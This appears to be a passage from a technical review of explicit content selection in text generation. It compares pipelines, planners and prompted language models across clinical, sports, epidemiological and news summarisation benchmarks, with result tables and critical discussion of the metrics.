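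It seems that a selector could still improve the content choices of newer models. Dua and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write discharge summaries from the MIMIC-III notes without guidance. Its summaries contained 6,814 facts that the notes supported, slightly more than the 6,301 in the physicians' summaries, but they covered only 2,091 of the physicians' supported facts, or 33%. A model of the same size with medical training covered 43%. Both models included about as much supported information as the physicians did, but much of it was different, and some of their choices may have been just as good.

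Lin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write hospital courses for 25 admissions without guidance. The trained selector and GPT-5-mini then each ranked the sentences in the notes by importance, and Gemini checked which of the top-ranked sentences were missing from its summaries. Two physicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked missing sentences from each method without knowing which method had chosen them.

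| Missing sentences that physicians confirmed as important | Trained selector | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one physician | 141 of 250 | 83 of 250 |
| Confirmed by both physicians | 71 of 250 | 17 of 250 |

The physicians judged whether each omission mattered, so their judgments are better evidence for a separate selector than agreement with an old summary. In 24 of the 25 summaries, the selector found at least one omission that both physicians considered important. It cost about $0.002 per admission to run, compared with $0.13 for GPT-5-mini.

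The two methods did about equally well on the single highest-ranked sentence, so the advantage was not uniform. The physicians also disagreed on more than a quarter of the selector's candidates. They reviewed no sentences chosen for being unimportant, so the experiment did not test how readily they would confirm any sentence they were shown. GPT-5-mini is a small model, and a stronger one might have done better.

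Lin and colleagues used their selector only to check finished summaries. They suggest that it could also guide the writing, as in SPEER, or that the language model could revise its draft to include the missing sentences. Either approach would test whether the selector improves the summary as a whole, since adding a fact to a summary of fixed length means removing something else.

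## Pipelines against single models for turning data into text

A program can check a text against a table much more exactly than against a set of clinical notes, since "Thomas scored 23 points" either matches a cell or doesn't. Tables and lists of facts therefore allow cleaner comparisons between pipelines and end-to-end models. The classic experiments date from 2017 to 2021, before people could simply prompt a large language model, so their scores are outdated. Their designs are still useful because some separate choosing content from ordering it.

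### Basketball reports and a simple template

*Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) introduced RotoWire, a collection of 4,853 professionally written reports on NBA games, each paired with the game's statistics. The average game has 628 records, such as "Isaiah Thomas, points, 23", and the average report has 337 words.

To score a report, a program first extracts the records it mentions. The program pairs names with numbers in the same sentence, and a classifier predicts what each number measures. It does this for the human report and the machine's, then computes three scores:

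- **Content selection** is the precision and recall of the machine's records against the human's.
- **Accuracy** is the share of the machine's records that match the table. Wiseman and colleagues call this relation generation.
- **Ordering** measures how few edits turn the machine's sequence of records into the human's. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one record, or swaps two neighbours.

Suppose a human report includes the Celtics' 105 points, the Pacers' 99, Isaiah Thomas's 23 and Kelly Olynyk's 16, in that order. A machine's report includes the Pacers' 99 points, the Celtics' 105, Thomas's 23, Jeff Teague's 20 and nine assists by Thomas, who had five. Four of its five records match the table, so its accuracy is 0.8. Three of the five also appear in the human report, which gives a selection precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.75. Turning one sequence into the other takes three edits.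 The ordering score is one minus the number of edits divided by the longer length, which is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4.

Only one of those edits, the swap of the two teams, concerns order. The other two come from the machine's choice of records, so a report with the shared records in perfect order would score only 0.6. The ordering score therefore partly measures content selection.

Wiseman and colleagues compared several neural models with a template that a person could write in minutes. The template reports the result, gives the same statistics for each of the six highest scorers and adds a stock closing sentence. These are the test scores:

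| Measure | Template | Best neural model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct records per report | 49.6 | 12.8 |
| Accuracy | 99.3% | 71.8% |
| Selection precision | 18.5% | 22.2% |
| Selection recall | 64.7% | 27.2% |
| Ordering | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| BLEU | 6.8 | 14.5 |

The template's recall was more than twice as high as the neural model's, mostly because it included four times as many correct records. Its F1 score for selection was also higher, at 28.8 against 24.4, so choosing the six highest scorers was a better selection rule than what the neural model had learned. The neural model had twice the BLEU score, even though one of its reports mistakenly named the Rockets as both teams in a rebounding comparison. Across the models, Wiseman and colleagues found no apparent correlation between BLEU and the scores for selection or ordering.

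### Choosing the records before writing

Puduppully, Dong and Lapata (2018), in *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning*, gave a neural model an explicit plan. Their system works in four steps:

1. A network turns each record into a vector and compares it with all the others. If a player scored many points, the player's rebounds are probably worth mentioning too.
2. A gate multiplies each number in the vector by a value between 0 and 1. This can weaken a record but does not remove it.
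3. A planner picks records one at a time. If *h*<sub>*k*</sub> summarises the choices so far, *r*<sub>*j*</sub> is the gated vector of record *j* and *W* is a learned matrix, the probability that record *j* comes next is proportional to exp(*h*<sub>*k*</sub><sup>⊤</sup>*W r*<sub>*j*</sub>).
4. A writer attends only to the chosen records, in the planned order, and can copy their values into the text.

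RotoWire contains no plans, so the researchers extracted them from the human reports with a program like the one used for scoring. They then tested the gate and the planner separately on the development data:

| System | Accuracy | Selection precision | Selection recall | Ordering | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75.1% | 28.0% | 32.7% | 15.0 | 13.3 |
| Gate only | 80.6% | 28.6% | 35.2% | 15.1 | 13.5 |
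| Planner only | 84.9% | 29.6% | 44.7% | 15.8 | 14.5 |
| Gate and planner | 87.5% | 33.5% | 51.2% | 18.6 | 16.2 |
| Oracle plan | 89.2% | 88.5% | 85.8% | 78.5 | 24.1 |

Puduppully and colleagues call the gate "content selection" and the planner "content planning", and conclude that both help. The planner also selects content, since it determines which records the writer receives. On its own, the planner raised recall by 12 points and the ordering score by less than one, so most of its benefit comes from choosing more of the right records rather than ordering them better.

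The writer followed its plan closely. Its text contained more than 93% of the planned records, and more than 85% of the records in the text came from the plan. The plans were weaker, containing only 53.7% of the records in the human reports. Multiplying the two recalls (93% and 53.7%) gives an expected coverage of about 0.50, close to the system's actual 0.51. The predicted plans achieved 27% of the BLEU gain available from oracle plans. This is a larger share than the news summarisers gained from their predicted keywords and entities, though those studies used ROUGE.

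Even with a good plan, the text generator still added false statements. In a report on a game that the Celtics lost 104–88, it listed two of their players with 18 and 17 points, then added that the rest of the team "combined to score just seven points", when they had scored 53.

RotoWire scores from different papers are hard to compare because the scoring method has changed. Puduppully and colleagues corrected an error in the original scoring program, which had ignored numbers written as words. A later study began counting repeated records, which lowered the 2017 model's selection precision from 29.5% to 20.3% for the same reports.

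### Planning by paragraph

That later study was *Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning* (Puduppully and Lapata, 2021). Its plans specify only which players, teams or events each paragraph covers. About 92% of the paragraphs in RotoWire concern one player or a pair, sometimes with their teams, so a program can list every such combination as a candidate. The planner selects and orders candidates. The writer receives all the statistics for the chosen players and selects among them, so selection is explicit for players but implicit for their statistics.

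Puduppully and Lapata tested the design on RotoWire and on a larger collection of about 26,300 baseball games:

| Measure | Basketball, no plan | Basketball, plan | Baseball, no plan | Baseball, plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.3% | 97.6% | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| Selection F1 | 28.1% | 42.9% | 42.2% | 46.8% |
| Ordering | 12.1 | 17.7 | 21.9 | 21.8 |
| BLEU | 14.0 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 12.6 |

On baseball, the plan improved selection and left the ordering score unchanged. The condition without a plan also used explicit selection. The researchers had already reduced its input to the four best players and, for baseball, the scoring plays, so the table compares a learned planner with a simple rule.

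On basketball, the planner's choice of players and teams matched the human reports with an F1 score of 77%, and the text followed these choices almost perfectly. For individual statistics, F1 was only 42.9%. Much of the remaining disagreement with the human reports was therefore probably about which of a player's numbers to mention. That choice was left to the writer, and two sports journalists might also disagree about it.

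Single models still scored higher on some measures. The system in *A Hierarchical Model for Data-to-Text Generation* (2019), which has no separate planner, had the highest BLEU score on basketball (17.2 against 15.5 for the paragraph planner). Puduppully and Lapata attribute their planner's lower score to short opening paragraphs. Despite its higher BLEU score, the hierarchical model chose content less well than the paragraph planner, with a selection F1 of only 31.7%.

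A model can also select content while it writes. *Neural Data-to-Text Generation with Dynamic Content Planning* (2020) describes a model that uses the text so far to choose records, and reports better scores than earlier systems for accuracy, selection, ordering and BLEU. Like the jointly trained selectors for weather reports and headlines, it has a distinct selection mechanism but no fixed plan that a person could edit beforehand.

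A planner that selects content well may not order it well. One of the planners in *Stepwise Extractive Summarization and Planning with Structured Transformers* (2020) chose basketball records particularly well but did worse than an earlier system by Puduppully and colleagues on ordering and BLEU.

### When every fact must appear

WebNLG, another benchmark, requires no content selection. Each input is a set of up to seven facts, such as "John, employer, IBM", and the text must express all of them and nothing else. The system still has to order the facts, divide them into sentences and choose the words. Any gain from planning on WebNLG therefore can't come from selecting better content.

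In *Step-by-Step*, Moryossef, Goldberg and Dagan (2019) built a planner that doesn't use a neural network. It lists every way to order the facts and divide them into sentences. Two facts give 12 possible plans, and one example with five facts gives 9,460. The planner scores each plan by how typical it is of human texts, using features such as the number of facts per sentence and which kinds of fact follow each other. A neural model then writes each sentence from its part of the plan, independently of the other sentences.

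One of the researchers checked 440 facts in texts from this system and from a strong end-to-end model, without knowing which system had written which text:

| Outcome | Planner and writer | End-to-end model |
|---|---|---|
| Fact expressed correctly | 417 | 360 |
| Fact omitted | 6 | 41 |
| Fact expressed wrongly | 17 | 39 |
| Extra fact, repeated or invented | 3 | 29 |

The plan almost eliminated omissions and additions, but raters found the two systems equally fluent, and BLEU was nearly the same (47.4 and 46.5). Some of the improvement may come from writing one short sentence at a time, so the model has fewer facts to handle at once. Moryossef and colleagues expected this effect but did not test it separately from the plan.

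They also tested the effect of order by replacing the best plan with a random one from the top 10%, and BLEU fell by about four points, to about 43.4. The facts and the model that wrote the text were the same, so the drop came only from order and sentence division. Readers may not have minded the less typical orders, though.

### Subjects missing from the training data

WebNLG also tests models on subjects that are not in its training data. *Neural data-to-text generation* (Castro Ferreira, van der Lee and colleagues, 2019) used it to compare end-to-end models with a five-step neural pipeline that orders the facts, divides them into sentences, chooses phrases, inserts names and pronouns, and fixes the grammar. The team built each system in two versions, one with a transformer and one with a GRU, an older recurrent network. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated how clearly each text expressed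 the data.

| System | BLEU, familiar subjects | BLEU, new subjects | Clarity, familiar subjects | Clarity, new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU pipeline | 55.75 | 38.55 | 5.48 | 4.67 |
| GRU end-to-end | 57.20 | 6.25 | 5.21 | 3.03 |
| Transformer pipeline | 56.35 | 38.92 | 5.49 | 3.64 |
| Transformer end-to-end | 50.79 | 5.88 | 5.15 | 3.81 |
| Pipeline with random choices | 41.72 | 41.51 | 4.73 | 3.86 |

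The end-to-end GRU had the best BLEU score on familiar subjects, but its score dropped sharply on new ones. Given four facts about the Swedish songwriter Ace Wilder, the end-to-end transformer wrote "Test pilot Elliot See was born in Dallas and died in St. Louis." The GRU pipeline wrote that Wilder was born in Sweden and performs as a songwriter, which is true but omits two of the four facts.

A likely reason for the pipelines' advantage on new subjects is that they inserted unfamiliar names by a simple rule, while the end-to-end models had to produce them. Better ordering does not explain the advantage. On new subjects, the pipelines' ordering step reproduced a human order only about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for a random order, and the pipeline that made its choices at random had the highest BLEU score. BLEU rewards correct names, which may also be why the human ratings differ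 from it. People rated the end-to-end transformer slightly above the transformer pipeline on new subjects, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The pipelines also lost facts, although none of their steps was supposed to select content. In a sample of outputs from the GRU pipeline, 77% still had every fact after ordering, 73% after division into sentences and 67% in the final text. The end-to-end GRU included every fact in only 47% of its texts. It added information in 41%, compared with 1% for the pipeline.

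UPF-FORGe, a pipeline of hand-written rules, was the most reliable system on new subjects, with a clarity rating of 5.24. But its developers had designed it with all the subjects in mind, so none of them was really new to it.

### What pretrained language models changed

Models trained on huge amounts of general text have removed much of this difference. Van Miltenburg and Lin describe English WebNLG as more or less solved by end-to-end models, and research has moved to languages with less data. WebNLG does not involve content selection, however. Van Miltenburg and Lin still consider rules and templates the most reliable choice for text that nobody checks, because they do not hallucinate.

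In *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation*, Mahapatra and Garain (2024) trained 12 models on five datasets, including WebNLG. Larger models wrote more readable and informative text but were sometimes less faithful to the data. The largest family they tested was Llama 2, so this may not hold for current models.

A recent test on basketball reports does involve selection. *Towards Improving Interpretability of Language Model Generation through a Structured Knowledge Discovery* (2025) adds a component that picks out relevant records for T5 and BART, two pretrained models from around 2020. Three graduate students rated reports on 30 games from 0 to 5:

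| Model | Coverage | Accuracy | Coherence | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 3.47 | 3.17 | 3.20 | 4.20 |
| T5 with selector | 4.10 | 3.97 | 3.40 | 3.57 |
| BART | 3.87 | 3.37 | 3.63 | 4.27 |
| BART with selector | 4.13 | 4.03 | 3.57 | 3.73 |

With both models, the selector made the reports more accurate and more complete but less fluent. A reader who wants the right numbers would probably accept the less fluent text.

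Prompted models can also reason about the data before they write. In *BADGE*, Chiang, Chao and colleagues (2024) got the best badminton reports from GPT-4 when they asked it to reason step by step first. By contrast, *High-quality Data-to-Text Generation for Severely Under-Resourced Languages with Out-of-the-box Large Language Models* (2024) uses only direct prompts, which had done better than step-by-step reasoning in small preliminary tests.

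### Computing the facts before writing

Some data sets are too large to fit in a prompt. *EpiNarrate* (Datta, Venkatramanan and colleagues, 2026) generates reports from projections of COVID-19 hospitalisations and deaths. Its example has five scenarios, three outcomes, four population groups, 50 regions, 52 weeks and 23 levels of uncertainty, which multiply to about 3.6 million numbers, although the paper gives 1.6 million. The facts worth reporting are mostly comparisons, such as how many deaths a vaccination campaign would prevent, and these have to be calculated from the data.

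EpiNarrate calculates them before any writing starts. In one set of projections, Scenario A has no vaccination campaign. B and C vaccinate people at high risk, D and E vaccinate everyone eligible, and each pair has one campaign with the usual timing and one that starts early. The system works as follows:

1. A language model identifies what varies between the scenarios, here the target group and the timing.
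2. A program combines scenarios into groups and computes their figures.
3. Rules keep only fair comparisons. B against C isolates the effect of timing, but B against E would mix timing with the target group.
4. A statistical method ranks figures for individual states by how much they differ from what regional and category totals would predict.
5. A language model writes the summary. Before each point, it lists the rows, values and arithmetic it will use, and a program later deletes these notes.

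Five scenarios can form 31 groups, which make 465 pairs, and the rules keep about ten of those pairs. Most of the content selection for the national summary therefore consists of deciding which comparisons make sense, before any ranking by importance.

Datta and colleagues compared EpiNarrate, which used the fairly small Gemma 4 26B, with GPT 5.5 prompted directly. They also tested Gemma 4 with two prompts, one to plan the content and one to write the text. A language model checked the numerical claims and judged how well the outputs covered the key points in the experts' reports.

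| Projections and measure | EpiNarrate | GPT 5.5 | Plan prompt, then writing prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 17, claims verified | 100% of 26 | 100% of 15 | 20% of 5 |
| Round 17, coverage | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Round 18, claims verified | 89% of 34 | 88% of 28 | 20% of 5 |
| Round 18, coverage | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Round 19, claims verified | 100% of 30 | 100% of 13 | 0% of 6 |
| Round 19, coverage | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

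GPT 5.5, prompted directly, was as accurate as EpiNarrate in two rounds and almost as accurate in the third, and it came closer to the experts' style in all three. EpiNarrate had better coverage, but its lead was small in Round 18. Claude Opus 4.6, also prompted directly, was less accurate than GPT 5.5 in Rounds 17 and 18, with 75% and 60% of its claims verified.

The poor results of the two-prompt version suggest that a separate planning step is not enough. That version used the same model as EpiNarrate but had no computed comparisons to choose from. Its writing step also dropped the names of scenarios, producing statements such as "the model projects 1,707 deaths" that the checker could not match to any scenario.

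The comparison with GPT 5.5 mixes the effect of content selection with other differences between the systems. GPT 5.5 received only a random sample of the rows, so it could not have calculated some of the comparisons that EpiNarrate reported. The accuracy checker could also consult EpiNarrate's notes, which made EpiNarrate's claims easier to verify. Giving GPT 5.5 the list of computed facts would have shown how much of the gap comes from the list and how much from the rest of the system, but Datta and colleagues did not do this.

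The tests of EpiNarrate's individual parts are more informative. Without the structure that defines valid comparisons, coverage in Round 19 fell from 0.78 to 0.28, below GPT 5.5's, although the numbers remained correct. Without the notes before each point, the summary made 46 numerical claims instead of 30, but only 70% passed the check. The selection step therefore mainly improved coverage, and the notes mainly improved accuracy.

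The results for ranking state figures were more mixed. Experts gave high ratings to findings about age, such as the unusually large share of projected deaths among people over 65 in Alaska and Mississippi. They rated some of the surprising hospitalisation figures lower, possibly because these needed more context or mattered less for policy.

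## Extracting or planning first with prompted language models

The easiest way to make content selection explicit is to prompt the same language model twice, first for the important content and then for the text. This requires no training, and because the same model writes the text, any difference from a direct prompt must come from the procedure. GPT-4's own list of three entities brought no overall improvement in Lin and Zeldes's test, but a list of whole sentences gives the model much more information than three names.

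### Listing thirty sentences first

Du, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning*, had three open models summarise 300 long reports by US government agencies. They compared a direct prompt with two versions of a method in which the model first lists 30 key sentences:

- **One call.** The model writes the list and then the summary in a single response.
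- **Two calls.** The first call produces only the list. The second starts afresh with the report and the list, and the prompt tells the model to focus only on the listed points.

They also replaced the model's list with one from LexRank, a 2004 algorithm that favours sentences similar to many others in the document. The table includes two automatic faithfulness scores. SummaC estimates whether the source supports each summary sentence. FactScore splits the summary into small claims and uses GPT-4o-mini to check them against the source.

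| Model and method | ROUGE-L | SummaC | FactScore | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, direct | 43.1 | 48.0 | 90.0 | 491 |
| Qwen3 8B, one call | 38.8 | 46.5 | 85.7 | 407 |
| Qwen3 8B, two calls | 47.2 | 65.7 | 91.1 | 709 |
| Qwen3 8B, LexRank's list | 46.8 | 59.0 | 88.7 | 650 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 45.5 | 53.5 | 78.8 | 532 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one call | 39.6 | 59.2 | 88.5 | 382 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two calls | 47.2 | 65.7 | 83.4 | 566 |
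| Llama 3.1 8B, LexRank's list | 45.9 | 64.2 | 77.1 | 520 |
| Qwen3 32B, direct | 43.2 | 48.1 | 90.3 | 453 |
| Qwen3 32B, one call | 45.8 | 50.2 | 86.4 | 571 |
| Qwen3 32B, two calls | 46.4 | 60.8 | 90.0 | 620 |
| Qwen3 32B, LexRank's list | 45.1 | 56.2 | 87.7 | 533 |

Using two calls raised ROUGE-L and SummaC for all three models. With one call, Qwen3 8B scored worse on every metric than with a direct prompt, while the other two models had mixed results. Du and colleagues suggest that a model follows instructions more reliably when each call has a single task. The two smaller models wrote much shorter summaries with one call, perhaps because they had already written 30 sentences in the same response.

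The model's judgement of importance may not explain the two-call version's gains. LexRank often picked section headings, such as "How will the IDFC be managed?", which contain no facts about the agency. Yet with Qwen3 8B, LexRank's list achieved 90% of the two-call version's gain in ROUGE-L and 62% of its gain in SummaC.

Another list came from ContextCite, which removes parts of the source and measures how much less likely the model's original summary becomes. This identifies the sentences the model relied on when it selected content implicitly. Giving Qwen3 8B this list raised ROUGE-L to 46.6, achieving 85% of the two-call gain. Since the list mostly repeated the model's own earlier selection, better selection is unlikely to explain the improvement. With Llama 3.1, the same method lowered ROUGE-L by 1.4 points.

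Summary length is a more likely explanation for much of the gain in ROUGE-L. Du and colleagues tried six methods with Qwen3 8B, including one that has the model answer guiding questions first. The longer a method's summaries were, the higher it scored on both ROUGE-L and SummaC. The same was true of ROUGE-L for the five methods they tried with Qwen3 32B.

Length can't explain everything, though, because with LexRank's list, Llama 3.1's SummaC score rose by almost 11 points while its summaries became slightly shorter. A model with source sentences in its prompt may stay closer to their wording, which SummaC probably rewards. FactScore, which checks separate claims, changed much less. With two calls, it rose by 4.6 points for Llama 3.1 and 1.1 for Qwen3 8B, and fell by 0.3 for Qwen3 32B.

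### Thirty points for four sentences

On 272 meeting summaries, the same two-call method changed ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, by less than one point and SummaC by less than half a point with every model. FactScore rose by 3.3 to 5.3 points.

Each reference summary in this collection answers a question about a meeting, such as why a designer preferred ordinary batteries to solar cells for a remote control. The prompt's instructions omit the question and call for a four-sentence summary of decisions, action items and important discussion points. Thirty points cannot fit into four sentences, so the writer still has to do most of the selection. Thirty sentences are about the right amount of content for a one-page summary of a government report, which may be why the list had more effect there.

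Meetings also showed a weakness of selecting whole sentences. ContextCite's highlights from one meeting included "Mm-hmm", "Yeah" and a remark about going to sit alone. Qwen3 8B was prompted to extract sentences, but it rewrote the conversation as statements that make sense without their context, such as that the industrial designer had noted how cheap printed circuit boards are to make. This made its list more useful, but a program can't find such a statement in the transcript by searching for its words.

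### Extracting and planning with GPT-4.1

A larger comparison found less benefit. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, tested eight prompting strategies on GPT-4.1, using 100 documents from each of eight collections that range from chat messages to scientific papers. They also gave a plain prompt to three reasoning models, o1, o3 and GPT-5. Two of the strategies are relevant here:

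- **Extract, then write.** GPT-4.1 copies out the most important sentences, up to 14 for a long document, and then writes a summary from them with the document still in the prompt.
- **Plan, then write.** GPT-4.1 first describes the type of document, the purpose, audience, style and suitable length of the summary, and three to five categories of information to cover. It then writes the summary according to this plan.

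The second strategy leaves most content selection to the writer, because the plan contains categories rather than facts.

The table gives averages over the eight collections for prompts with no example summaries and for prompts with two. The ROUGE score is the average of three versions of ROUGE, and AlignScore is another automatic measure of how well the source supports the summary.

| Model and prompt | ROUGE, no examples | SummaC, no examples | AlignScore, no examples | ROUGE, two examples | SummaC, two examples | AlignScore, two examples |
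|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, plain | 19.2 | 34.1 | 72.2 | 21.6 | 35.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-4.1, extract first | 19.7 | 33.8 | 61.7 | 20.9 | 33.1 | 59.5 |
| GPT-4.1, plan first | 16.8 | 29.5 | 60.3 | 18.0 | 29.9 | 60.6 |
| GPT-5, plain | 17.0 | 34.5 | 72.9 | 18.4 | 35.9 | 70.0 |

Without examples in the prompt, extracting first raised ROUGE by half a point and planning first lowered it by more than two points. Adding two examples to the plain prompt raised ROUGE by 2.4 points, a larger gain than any of the eight strategies achieved without examples. The plain prompt then had the highest average ROUGE, but by only 0.05 points over a strategy that repeatedly revises the summary. The two examples show a model what people include in their summaries, but also how long the summaries are and how people word them, so the gain may not come from better selection.

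The plain prompt with two examples also had the lowest AlignScore of the twelve systems, although SummaC rose slightly at the same time. AlignScore's results were strange for the collection of scientific papers. With two examples in the prompt, GPT-5 scored 85.6, the plain GPT-4.1 prompt 26.1 and extract-then-write 8.7. A score of 8.7 suggests that the papers support almost nothing in the summaries, but human raters gave extract-then-write 3.7 out of 5 for faithfulness on papers from the same collection, so the low score is probably partly due to the metric itself. This collection accounts for 9.6 of the 10.5 points by which GPT-5's average exceeds that of extract-then-write.

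The results without examples are harder to check because some rows of the published faithfulness table appear to list the collections in a different order, so only the averages are usable.

### The trade-off between quality and faithfulness

Yuan and Zhang's main conclusion is that a summary's quality trades off against its faithfulness. They measured quality with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a summary with that of the human reference, and faithfulness with AlignScore. Across the twelve systems, the two scores had a statistically significant correlation of −0.685 (*p* = 0.014).

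Three of those twelve systems are reasoning models, and all three had low BERTScores and fairly high AlignScores. Across the nine GPT-4.1 prompts, the published averages of the two scores have a correlation of only about −0.3, which could easily be chance with so few points. The trade-off is therefore mostly a difference between GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models, and is weak evidence that asking one model to extract or plan first makes its summaries less faithful.

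Reasoning models could also select content while reasoning before they answer, but more reasoning did not reliably help. Yuan and Zhang found that GPT-5's faithfulness scores fell on three datasets as they raised its reasoning setting, while ROUGE and BERTScore stayed about the same. Larger reasoning budgets gave mixed results with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its ROUGE score on scientific papers fell from 22.8 with no reasoning to 19.5 with the largest budget.

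### What extraction left out

Two PhD students rated summaries from three of the collections on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings reveal a cost of extraction that ROUGE missed:

| Model and prompt | Conciseness | Completeness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, plain | 4.03 | 3.82 | 4.22 |
| GPT-4.1, extract first | 4.42 | 2.77 | 3.98 |
| GPT-5, plain | 3.17 | 4.48 | 4.42 |

Extracting first lowered completeness by more than a point. In one example, the source explained how to cut vegetables into thin sticks. The summary included cutting the vegetable into rectangular chunks and keeping the sticks uniform, but omitted slicing the chunks, stacking the slices and cutting them again. Although the prompt still contained the full article, it instructed GPT-4.1 to preserve the essential facts that the extracted sentences supported, and those sentences did not include this step.

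GPT-5 received the highest rating for completeness without a separate selection step, but its summaries were also the least concise. Changing the model improved these readers' ratings of completeness, while adding extraction lowered them.

An automatic judge based on a GPT model barely penalized the missing content, giving extract-then-write an average of 4.68 for completeness and 4.99 for faithfulness over all eight collections. The students rated a different set of collections, but the gap between their scores and the judge's is large enough to suggest that the judge was too lenient, as GPT-4o was when it checked lists of instructions.

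### How well prompted models select passages

Extraction can only help if the model extracts the right sentences. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* tests only this step, without having a model write from the selected passages. It combines six datasets in which people marked the correct passages. A typical instruction is to select all the sentences about the government's response to Hurricane Andrew in a set of news articles.

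Three of the six tasks came with training data. The table compares two large prompted models from 2024 with the best trained version of Llama 3 8B. Each row uses the task's own score, where 100 is perfect.

| Task | Trained Llama 3 8B | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find evidence for or against a medical claim | 72.1 | 58.6 | 54.5 |
| Find evidence for a debating argument | 64.1 | 39.0 | 49.6 |
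| Pick one to three sentences on an aspect of a news article | 43.2 | 32.8 | 31.3 |

A small model with suitable training beat the larger prompted models on all three tasks, as the trained selectors did on hospital notes. Newer models may have narrowed the gap. Training can also help when a task has no training examples of its own. The researchers had three large models follow thousands of varied selection instructions, then trained Llama 3 8B on the passages those models chose. Its average F1 score over the six tasks rose from 41.9 to 45.7.

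The task most like ordinary summarisation asks for the salient phrases in a set of news articles without naming a topic. Larger models had no clear advantage on it. Llama 3 8B scored 42.9 with two examples in the prompt and 36.6 without, while the 405B version scored 35.1 and Claude 3 Opus scored 43.7. The task is probably difficult partly because people disagree about what is salient.

Prompted models also tend to stop too early when the correct selection is long. The researchers therefore gave nine models one document at a time and joined the results. This clearly improved scores on two tasks whose correct selections averaged 955 and 436 tokens. On tasks with selections of 47 and 32 tokens, it made almost no difference or lowered scores slightly. A user who wants a long list of facts from several documents should probably ask for each document's facts separately, although the model then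 can't detect facts repeated across documents.

Selecting passages first also makes the text easier to check, which none of these scores measures. If a program records which passages the model used for each sentence, a reader can compare the sentence with those passages instead of searching the whole source. A program that looks for evidence only after the text is finished may find a passage that supports the sentence but played no part in producing it. Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) select passages before writing and restrict the model's decoding so that it copies each passage exactly. Readers get this benefit even if selection doesn't improve the summary, but the passages must be exact copies, and Du and colleagues' highlights are reworded.

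### Selecting among finished sentences

With several source documents, a list of important passages can easily contain the same fact many times. An algorithm can select for variety as well as importance, as in *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), where the selection consists of key points. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, apply such an algorithm after the writing instead:

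1. A language model writes 12 summaries of the same source.
2. A program splits them into sentences and removes exact duplicates.
3. Each sentence gets a score for coverage, based on its word overlap with the source, and one for factuality from MiniCheck, a model that estimates whether the source supports a sentence. Each pair of sentences gets a score for similarity.
4. The program selects a fixed number of sentences that score well and repeat each other as little as possible.
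5. It arranges them in the order of the most similar sentences in the source, with no rewriting.

In the basic form of step 4, the program chooses the sentences that maximise

$$\sum_i u_i z_i - \alpha \sum_{i<j} R_{ij}\, z_i z_j$$

Here *z*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if the program selects sentence *i* and 0 otherwise, *u*<sub>*i*</sub> combines the sentence's coverage and factuality, *R*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the similarity of two sentences, and *α* sets the penalty for repetition. Suppose *α* is 0.5 and the program must select two of three sentences, whose *u*<sub>*i*</sub> values are 0.9, 0.85 and 0.7. The first two are nearly the same, with a similarity of 0.9, while the third has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. The first two together score 1.75 − 0.45, or 1.30. The first and third score 1.60 − 0.05, or 1.55, so the program selects them even though the third sentence has the lowest value.

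The main experiments use a different formula, based on a matrix determinant, which also penalises similar sentences. The choice of formula made little difference. With Llama 3.1 8B on Multi-News, a collection of related news articles, all three versions that Wang and colleagues compared had MiniCheck scores between 83.0 and 83.3.

This method keeps implicit selection and adds an explicit step. The model decides what to mention 12 times, and the program then chooses from the results. It can remove an unsupported sentence or combine facts from different summaries, but it can't recover a fact that all 12 summaries left out. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

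| Score | Multi-News, direct | Multi-News, selected | CNN and Daily Mail, direct | CNN and Daily Mail, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 60.5 | 83.2 | 76.0 | 87.6 |
| AlignScore | 59.0 | 72.6 | 75.1 | 79.6 |
| FaithLens | 68.5 | 95.1 | 99.1 | 98.9 |
| ROUGE-1 | 38.8 | 32.2 | 39.0 | 26.4 |

The gain in MiniCheck score is partly circular, because the program used MiniCheck to choose the sentences. It did not use AlignScore or FaithLens, a newer checking model, for this selection, and both scores rose substantially on Multi-News. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the AlignScore score rose less and the FaithLens score did not change significantly.

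Short length alone does not explain why the method's summaries were more faithful. Wang and colleagues also tested PRIMERA, an older multi-document summariser, with a limit of three sentences. Its direct summaries averaged 75 words and scored 57.6 on MiniCheck, while the selected ones averaged 72 words and scored 92.3.

It is less clear whether mixing sentences from different summaries is necessary. Wang and colleagues did not test using the same scores to choose the best complete summary from the 12, which might achieve much of the gain without the risk of awkward transitions. One of Yuan and Zhang's strategies chose among three complete summaries, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. ROUGE rose by 0.7 points, but both faithfulness scores fell, so the result probably depends heavily on the judge.

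### What people thought of the selected summaries

Readers liked the selected summaries more than ROUGE would suggest. Twenty undergraduates compared 100 pairs of CNN and Daily Mail summaries, half of them from Llama 3.1 8B and half from the older BART. They did not know which summary came from which method. They preferred the selected summary in 61 pairs and the direct one in 26, and had no clear preference in the other 13. The average ratings from 1 to 5 were:

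| Quality | Direct | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| Support from the source | 4.03 | 4.47 |
| Relevance | 3.71 | 4.34 |
| Clarity | 3.61 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 3.33 | 4.22 |
| Coherence | 4.42 | 4.36 |

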